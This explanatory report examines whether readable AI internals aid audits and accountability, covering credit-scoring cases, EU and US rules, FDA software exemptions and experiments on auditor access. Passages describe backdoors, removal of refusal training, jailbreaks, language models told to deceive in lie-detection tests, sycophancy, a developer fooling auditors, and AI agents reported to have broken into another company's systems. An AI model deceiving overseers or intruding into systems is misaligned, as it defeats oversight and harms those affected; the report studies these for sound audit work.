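# Does inspectable internal structure improve the audit and accountability of AI systems?

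## What is inspectable structure, and what would it have to improve?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. Many of these systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers (the weights) until the outputs fit. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and a person who reads the weights one by one learns almost nothing about why the network refused someone. Engineers can also build systems whose inner working a person can at least partly read. A points table for credit is one, and a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers seems to be another. "Inspectable structure" means the parts of a system's inner working that a person can read and relate to its outputs.

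People hope that inspectable structure will make AI systems easier to check and the organisations behind them easier to hold responsible. Evidence that it helps with checking may not show that it helps with accountability.

### Audit and accountability

An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated criteria by someone who can report the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors belong to the organisation under audit. External auditors are independent, but the organisation hires them. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, do not work for the organisation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works. An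 audit therefore does not strictly need a readable system, and inspectable structure may or may not add anything.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard definition. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a body (a "forum"), which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, because publishing documents does not ensure that any particular forum examines them. With an AI system, the actor is the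 company or office that builds or uses it.

An audit can therefore succeed while accountability fails. Bovens's example is the public audit office, which can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes the same arrangement as a chain, in which one party has the right to information and another may have the right to sanction. If the link between them is missing, the finding leads to no sanction.

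Something close to this happened at Upstart, an American lending platform whose machine-learning model helps approve and price consumer loans. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, by a margin large enough to call for further investigation. It also identifies what the monitor believed was a workable alternative model with smaller disparities. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but declined a key one.

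Upstart and the monitor disagreed about when a fairer model counts as "as good" as the existing one. Any estimate of a model's accuracy is uncertain, and the monitor wanted Upstart to accept a fairer model whose likely accuracy fell within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart replied that this would reduce accuracy too much. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about it. The monitorship ended without an agreement.

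The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, so the case does not prove that Upstart broke the law. The audit still worked, because it found a disparity and a probable remedy. In Bovens's terms, Upstart explained itself and the monitor questioned and judged it, but the only visible consequence was a public report. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so there was some accountability, though it was thin.

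### Access and structure

Access means what an auditor may see or do, whether or not anyone can understand it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the usual ranking of access levels.

| Access | What the auditor may do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, nothing else |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer |
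| White-box | Also examine all the weights and the activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output), and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results |

They place an arrangement between grey-box and white-box access in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, which partly addresses a company's fear of theft. The last row is not really a higher level of access than the others, because an auditor could have every document about a model and still be unable to query it.

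Documents can reveal a cause that an auditor would be unlikely to find by querying the system. Cen and Alur note that around 2017 one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. But Cen and Alur also note that the same data and training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor needs the trained model itself to know what it does. They set black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more.

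An auditor with full access to a system may still be unable to understand what she sees. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran one of their experiments on four language models with openly available weights, the largest of which was Qwen 72B, with about 72 billion parameters. Even with almost complete access to the models, they had to train a second, smaller network on examples of honest and dishonest replies to tell whether a given reply was a lie. A system can also be easy to understand but closed to auditors. For example, a bank could score its customers with a one-page table and keep the table secret as proprietary information.

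In practice, simplicity and openness often change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, used 250 criteria until March 2026, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, and critics had long called its method over-complicated and opaque. SCHUFA says its new score runs from 100 to 999, adds up points for twelve criteria, and for the first time lets consumers see the same score as the companies that request it. The law firm PwC Legal describes the aim as a score that people can in principle reproduce for themselves. Because SCHUFA simplified the rule and opened it in one step, nobody could tell from a later fall in complaints alone which change had caused it.

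### Five kinds of system and one refused loan

The following case and its numbers are invented. A bank refuses a loan to a woman who has lived in the same flat for five years. The bank's file wrongly records that she moved in last month. She doesn't know about the error and suspects that the bank refused her because of her neighbourhood. A regulator sends an auditor. How the bank built its system determines what the auditor can examine.

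The bank may use a readable model, meaning one whose whole decision rule a person can read, such as a points score or a short decision tree. With a points score, the auditor has the full table of points. The applicant scored 570, and the bank requires 600. She got 10 points for time at her address but would have got 70 for five years. With the correct move-in date, she would score 630 and get the loan. Neighbourhood is not in the table, so it had no direct effect, though another item might partly act as a proxy for it. The auditor needs the tenancy contract to find out that the date is wrong, because the table cannot show this.

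In a modular pipeline, each component (module) has a defined task and a recorded input and output. Suppose one module extracts facts from the applicant's documents, a second estimates her risk of default, and a third compares the estimate with the bank's limit. The auditor has the records for each module. If the contract that went into the first module gives five years and the output gives one month, the auditor can tell that the error arose there without knowing how the module reads contracts. The second module may still be a neural network whose treatment of neighbourhoods nobody can see. It matters that the auditor has the records of this application as well as the system diagram. Cen and Alur call such a diagram a "model skeleton" and describe it as perhaps the most interpretable view of a system, but they warn that two systems with identical skeletons can behave very differently.

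A neural network with a symbolic layer is one kind of hybrid system, joining an opaque learned part to a part whose steps a person can read. Here the network takes the whole file as input and outputs named judgements, such as "steady income: yes" and "settled address: no". Written rules turn these into a decision, for instance by refusing loans above 5,000 euros to anyone without a settled address. The auditor has the judgements and the rule, can see that one judgement is false, and can work out that the opposite judgement would have led to a loan. But the auditor cannot see why the network output "no". It may have used the wrong date, or it may have learned to output "no" for people from certain streets.

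The bank might instead give the file to a language model that writes a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. The auditor gets a paragraph of ordinary prose saying that the applicant moved recently, that this suggests instability, and that the application should be refused. Of the five systems, this one gives her the most readable record. But the same network produced both the paragraph and the refusal, and it may have refused because of the neighbourhood even though the paragraph gives the move as the reason.

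The last case is an opaque network, which the auditor examines with interpretability tools, methods that read meaning from a network's activations or weights. She has the refusal, the weights, the activations for this file, and whatever the tools extract from them. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the activations. A probe might show that the activations contain the applicant's neighbourhood, but this would not show that the network used the neighbourhood to refuse the applicant. The Upstart monitor faced a related difficulty. It tested the model's input variables one at a time and found no strong sign that any of them stood in for race, national origin or sex. In a footnote, the monitor warns that a learned model can combine its inputs internally into new variables, that these might act as proxies even where no single input does, and that the monitor's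 method could not detect them.

An auditor who can query the system has an easy test that works on all five. She can resubmit the file with the right date and see whether the answer changes. This requires only black-box access, not inspectable structure. But she has to suspect the date first, and a file may contain hundreds of entries. Much of the potential benefit of structure is in helping her find where to look, and that benefit has to be compared with what she could get by having a machine try many changes.

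### Four tests of the evidence

Whatever the auditor holds, it can fail her in four ways, and the five systems are weak in different places.

Evidence is legible if the person who has to use it can understand it, so legibility depends on the reader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust in the most capable AI systems, partly because many details take an expert to interpret and partly because companies have good reason to keep some of them confidential. Readers can easily understand the points table but not raw activations.

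Faithful evidence shows what actually caused the output. In a report quoted by Casper and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST asks that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". The points table is faithful by construction, as long as the bank really uses it. A chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful, and neither is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision.

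A record is complete when nothing relevant is missing from it, and a record can look immaculate and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. The mail gateway's log proves that the email went out. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim. If the server's log has a gap at the relevant hour, the paper's verdict is "undecidable", however tidy the other records are. Because an event that the agent never wrote down leaves no trace in its log, checking for completeness requires a second record from a different source. For the loan, that could mean comparing the bank's log of decisions with the letters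 it sent to applicants.

Evidence is authentic if nobody has altered it. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes a ledger in which each entry is cryptographically chained to the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain. The chain protects only the entries that someone made, so the caution from Zhao and colleagues applies here too. Authenticity is also a problem for the simplest black-box audit. In 2026 Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Cen and Alur had written in 2024 that the results of such audits are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, partly by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

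### What would count as an improvement

If inspectable structure improves audits and accountability, it should do at least one of four things: help auditors find more of a system's faults, help them identify the causes correctly, reduce the time and money they need, or lead to more remedies.

Measuring what share of a system's faults an auditor finds requires knowing how many faults there are. Nobody knows this in a real audit, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with known or planted faults. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with a wide range of gaps in how they treat two groups, and scored a simulated auditor by how far its estimate of each gap was from the true one. They varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power, and found that these resources can partly replace one another. For estimating these gaps, queries and computing power mattered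 more than access. A fair comparison between a readable and an opaque system therefore has to give both auditors the same number of queries and the same computing power, because otherwise the readable system may do better only because its auditor had more of them.

An auditor can find a fault without finding its cause. If she blamed the refused loan on the neighbourhood when the cause was a false date in the file, she would advise retraining the model and leave the date uncorrected.

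Remedies are the outcome furthest from the system's design. The German consumer federation vzbv reviewed complaints from March to May 2026 about the new SCHUFA score, which has twelve published criteria. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people report that their scores fell although their finances hadn't changed, and that they received general replies or none when they asked why. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such problems are. One closely resembles the invented loan. A consumer disputed the age of the home address that SCHUFA had on file, and SCHUFA offered to correct it only if the consumer provided an official certificate of residence at their own expense.

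## What do laws and regulators ask to see?

A lender's duty to explain a refusal depends on where the person applied. American lenders have for decades had to give refused applicants specific reasons, such as their time at an address, and lenders in the European Union (EU) must give an explanation under two separate laws. None of these rules requires a readable model. They require reasons, documents, logs and test results, which a company can try to produce for almost any kind of system, though a readable design makes some of them easier to produce. A readable design can also help American medical software avoid device regulation entirely, because software that lets a doctor check the basis of its advice may be exempt.

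### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give an American lender 30 days from a complete application to tell a refused consumer the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she missed the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adds in its official commentary that a lender with a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, and must not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

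The commentary also offers ways to choose the reasons from a points score. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who only just passed, and names the items on which she fell furthest behind. In the invented loan case, people who just passed might average 50 points for time at their address, and she got 10. If no other item shows so large a gap, the bank has to give length of residence as a reason. She has lived in her flat for five years, so she would know at once, without an auditor, that the file was wrong.

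A neural network has no column of points to compare. The lender can estimate which inputs mattered with a post-hoc explanation, and Regulation B leaves the choice of method open. But the lender must give the applicant the actual reasons. If the estimate is wrong, the letter is wrong too, and perhaps nobody at the bank can tell. The rule is formally neutral about design, but a lender with an opaque model will find it harder to be sure it complies. Lenders must also keep the application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months, so an examiner can rerun an old refusal if the lender still has that version of the model.

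In the EU, data-protection law gives people who face a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that arose when a mobile operator refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company that ran the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that the company might comply by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

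That is close to resubmitting the loan file with the right date, which does not require a readable system. So a lender might meet this duty with an opaque network, and even publishing a model's whole formula might not satisfy it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person relies on the output of a high-risk AI system. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A bank could arguably describe the system's role without knowing much about how it works internally, and the courts have not yet settled how detailed an explanation of the "main elements" must be.

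### Documents, logs and inspections in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

| Provision | Who gets to see something | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic, architecture, data and signed test reports |
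| Article 12 | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | Automatic logs of events during use |
| Article 13 | Deployers | Instructions, and output that they can interpret |
| Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data sets, and source code as a last resort |
| Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office | A general-purpose model itself, through an interface or other technical means |

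The provider (the company that develops the system) writes the Annex IV documentation, which must set out the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how its software components feed into one another. For a points score, the table of points contains much of this information. The provider of a neural network can supply it by describing the architecture, training and tests, but Annex IV does not require the provider to show why the network reached a particular result.

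The logging duty is similarly loose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor the systems' operation. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit, so a bank with a modular pipeline would probably keep a better log than the law requires.

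Article 13 comes closest to a rule about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems that are transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This probably stops short of requiring readable models. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that the legislators expected some systems to have no such capacity.

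The Act gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the data that the provider used for training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Source code would show exactly how a points score decides, but for a neural network it mostly shows how to train and run the model, because the learned rule is in the weights. Annex VII lets an outside certifier examine a trained model and its parameters, also as a last resort. However, the Act allows providers of credit systems to certify their own systems, so a credit system may go into use without any outsider having examined its internals.

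The AI Office can examine general-purpose models more directly. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a scale that affects the whole EU market. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Models with systemic risk get the closest attention, and the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers report this figure themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking it.

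Article 92 has applied since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start then too, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, there will be little enforcement to show how strictly authorities read Article 13.

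### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors examine the same credit model to see whether the bank itself understands and controls it, since a bad model can lose the bank a great deal of money. From 2011, the Federal Reserve told American banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to document each model well enough that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it worked and its assumptions. It also recommended "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who were independent enough to get the model changed.

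Supervisors in effect accepted more black-box testing when a bank could not inspect a model's internals. If a bank bought a model from a vendor who kept the code secret, SR 11-7 advised the bank to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, in which the bank changes the inputs and observes the output.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. The withdrawn documents include 1997 examination guidance specifically on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Validation, monitoring and governance remain, as does validation of vendors' products, according to the FDIC statement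 in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The FDIC expects the new text to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the agencies' reason, that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out the problems themselves. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the guidance still covers other AI models.

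The exclusion means that supervisors have given the least direction on one of the hardest kinds of system to check. The agencies have told the invented bank what sound validation looks like if it estimates risk with a points score or an ordinary neural network, but not if it gives the file to a language model that writes out its reasoning. Regulation B still requires the bank to give the applicant the reasons for its decision, whichever system it uses.

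### The medical exemption, step by step

The clearest case of a rule that rewards inspectability applies to American medical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of this software do not have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device requirements, which for many devices include a review before sale. FDA's current guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a 2022 version. The agency published it on January 6 and reissued it on January 29.

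The software must meet all four criteria below. The examples of failure come from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026).

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave medical images and signals from sensors or laboratory tests alone | A treatment planner for cognitive impairment that also analyses brain scans |
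| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | A report-writing tool that draws on sources nobody can verify |
| 3 | Support a health professional with recommendations, without directing her | An alarm for sepsis, which also fails criterion 4 |
| 4 | Enable the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently | A tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |

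The first three criteria have little to do with whether anyone can read the software. Even a simple rule for measuring a tumour on a scan fails the first, because it analyses an image. Under the third, the FDA expects the software to offer a list of options, though it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option makes clinical sense and the software otherwise qualifies. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify.

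The fourth criterion tests inspectability. FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should list the data the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain them. They should also describe how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and what clinical studies found, so that a doctor can judge whether her patients resemble the ones in the data. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag any missing or corrupted data. Developers may follow these recommendations or enable independent review in some other way.

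One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It qualifies because the doctor can see which practice guidelines it applies, how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and whether anything was missing from the patient's record. Another program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The doctor gets the full study reports, an account of how the developer selected the studies, and the basis of the ranking. In both cases, the doctor could in principle reach an independent conclusion from the same material.

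An opaque model can still qualify for the exemption. FDA includes machine learning among the approaches that a developer may summarise, and says the summary "could include" the logic, at a level of detail that suits the user. But FDA also wants the recommendation to rest on information whose meaning the user can understand, and says that seeing clearly how the logic applied to the patient will help the user. The developer of a neural network would struggle to show this. The exemption therefore favours recommendations whose basis a doctor can check, and a readable rule is the easiest way to provide that basis.

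A readable rule does not satisfy FDA if the doctor has no time to read it. FDA would let a developer offer a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the tool instead predicts events in the next 24 hours, FDA means to oversee it as a device, even though the inputs are the same and the rule could be equally simple. FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have to act fast. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved this time limit from the third criterion to the fourth and still did not define when a decision is time-critical.

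Developers have complained more about disclosure. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the demands of the 2022 version "virtually impossible to meet" and says developers could not tell how much they had to reveal without giving away proprietary information. FDA still expects an adequate plain-language account, even of proprietary software. It now advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the doctor.

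When the exemption takes software out of the definition of a device, the doctor takes over much of the checking that FDA might have done. She sees one patient at a time and depends on the developer's own description of the software. She may well notice a wrong input or a guideline that does not fit, but she can't easily notice that the software gives worse advice to one group of patients across a whole country, which an auditor with many cases could find.

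FDA is considering a test for generative AI that depends much less on seeing inside the system. In August, it issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Many of these devices rest on another company's model, and the device maker may know little about that model's training data and architecture. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is exploring whether to assess such devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors. The maker would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the device, this second stage could range from a study of old patient records to a prospective trial. The discussion paper is not binding, and FDA's existing test for decision support still applies.

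In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, law professor Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system behind an official action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. In return, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Caputo argues that officials cannot answer for conduct that their overseers can't understand or trace to anyone. An agency could keep the dossier even for an opaque model, because it documents how the agency tested and managed the system.

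### Frontier models

The law mostly requires developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to publish documents. Under California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how much outside evaluators took part in the risk assessment, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California's auditor registry covers the people who do such work. These measures don't guarantee that auditors see more than the company chooses to show them.

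Brundage and colleagues link the access auditors get to the confidence an audit can justify. They define four assurance levels and recommend the first, which they consider the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would get more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

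The access that Brundage and colleagues propose includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access at higher levels. The list goes beyond model internals because a company can also cause harm through poor security or through a model that it uses only in-house. Auditors of a fully readable frontier model would still have most of this work to do. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a change to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

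### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies resist white-box access because an auditor might leak valuable secrets or personal data. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to ordinary query access. Goyal and colleagues note that people with only query access have worked out features of a model, extracted training data, trained a rival model on its answers and found ways around safeguards.

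Readable models have a similar problem. Anyone who obtains a bank's points table has a copy of the model, and applicants who know the table can change their behaviour to raise their scores. But the points table is safer for privacy than a large neural network, because it reveals almost nothing about any one past borrower, while the network may have memorised pieces of its training data.

Lawmakers have mostly responded by controlling who sees trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The AI Act requires authorities to protect the source code and trade secrets they obtain. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe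 and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A regulator can therefore learn more than the public if it has the power to request the information and someone who can understand it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of a private audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for even those members to read. The auditors would publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator. Companies already share confidential records with financial auditors and prospective buyers under similar terms, and let outside security testers attack their systems. The comparison is persuasive for documents but weaker for an AI-written summary, because the auditor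 then has to trust the AI system as well as the company.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open its model might offer the auditor more queries or computing power instead. But in their experiments, these were a much poorer substitute for access when the task was to catch a developer who tampers with the answers, so an auditor who suspects deception has the strongest reason to refuse such an offer.

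A company can also restrict supervised access so much that auditors can examine very little. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

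## What can an inside view show that outputs cannot?

Suppose the auditor wants to know how much more often a bank's model approves one group of applicants than another. She submits n applications from each group and compares the approval rates. At 95% confidence, her margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n). For a margin of 3 percentage points, she needs about 2,100 applications per group, and halving that margin would take four times as many. The formula does not depend on how the model works inside. Having the bank's whole points table would only save her from asking the bank for each answer. She would still need a sample of applicants, because the gap depends on who applies as well as on the rule.

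Rare faults are harder to find from outputs. Suppose the model wrongly refuses one application in a million because of an odd combination of branch code and address format. The chance of missing this fault in n random queries is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 3 million queries. At one query a second, that takes nearly five weeks. If the bank's system is a short list of rules and one of them causes these refusals, the auditor can find that rule in a few minutes by reading the list.

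A clean test result also doesn't rule out rare failures. An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 random queries can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300 wrong refusals among a million applicants.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can search for failures much better with access to a model's weights. Their paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Much of the argument rests on gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. With the weights, the auditor can compute this for every part of the input at once and use it to adjust the input towards a failure. Without them, she has to estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the outputs, which can take about a thousand queries per step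 for an input with a thousand parts.

An auditor can also alter the network's activations directly. This may help her test for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. If she doesn't know the trigger, she is unlikely to find it by chance, but she may be able to push the network into the internal state the trigger would produce. If the network still behaves well in that state, she has better grounds to trust it on ordinary inputs.

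White-box access also lets an auditor retrain the model. A developer may have taught a language model to refuse requests for dangerous information without removing that information. Researchers have undone such training with a small number of new examples. An auditor who tries this learns what someone who stole the model could get out of it.

Queries can reveal a fault, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove there is none. Casper and colleagues think an inside view can do better, and give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the chatbot's activations, the chatbot could hardly be adapting its answers to them. This seems right in principle, but the auditor can try only some classifiers,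 and those that fail may be too weak to detect the user's politics.

Searching training data can reveal things that are hard to find in the outputs or the weights. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The advantage of having the weights is less clear for language models than for image classifiers. Gradients are harder to use on text because an auditor can't change a word slightly, as she can the brightness of a pixel. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box attacks, and that people have found some of the most effective attacks by writing prompts by hand. Attackers have also broken closed models with attacks they developed on open ones. Cen and Alur add that black-box tests require no knowledge of a model's inner workings, so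 an auditor can run the same test on a points table and a neural network.

### How much extra access was worth in experiments

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much extra access helps an auditor. In each of three tasks, a small neural network (a probe) served as the auditor. They trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, its number of queries, and its size, which stood in for computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times. The results are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve, because a better-designed one might do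 more with the same resources.

In the fairness task, the audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, one of which was group membership. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries and estimated the gap between the groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This fits the sample-size calculation, since a gap between two averages already appears in the outputs. A real auditor might do worse than the probe, which had trained on 1,155 similar models with known true gaps.

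Access mattered much more in the task with the dishonest developer, who returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a substitute input that resembled the original but led to the opposite answer, with the model about equally confident in both answers. They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

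With only the model's answers, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had, because a bare "yes" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The total of roughly 0.69 is well above chance but far from reliable. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps traces of the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

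These figures depend on how skilfully the developer cheats. The researchers also tried a cruder version, in which the substitute was the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary, so their scores were near zero, and detection from the score alone was almost perfect. In both versions, the developer handed over genuine activations for the wrong input. A developer who also forged the activations might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect forging many layers to be difficult.

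To detect this fraud, an auditor needs a full copy of the model and has to know that the bank really uses it. She can then work out the right answer to each application and compare it with the bank's. A readable points table makes this easy, but she could do the same with an opaque network by running it, without understanding how it works.

The lie-detection task used the language models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers by language models. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

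Here one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 example conversations. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who set the required level of access after testing only Gemma would probably set it too low for Mistral.

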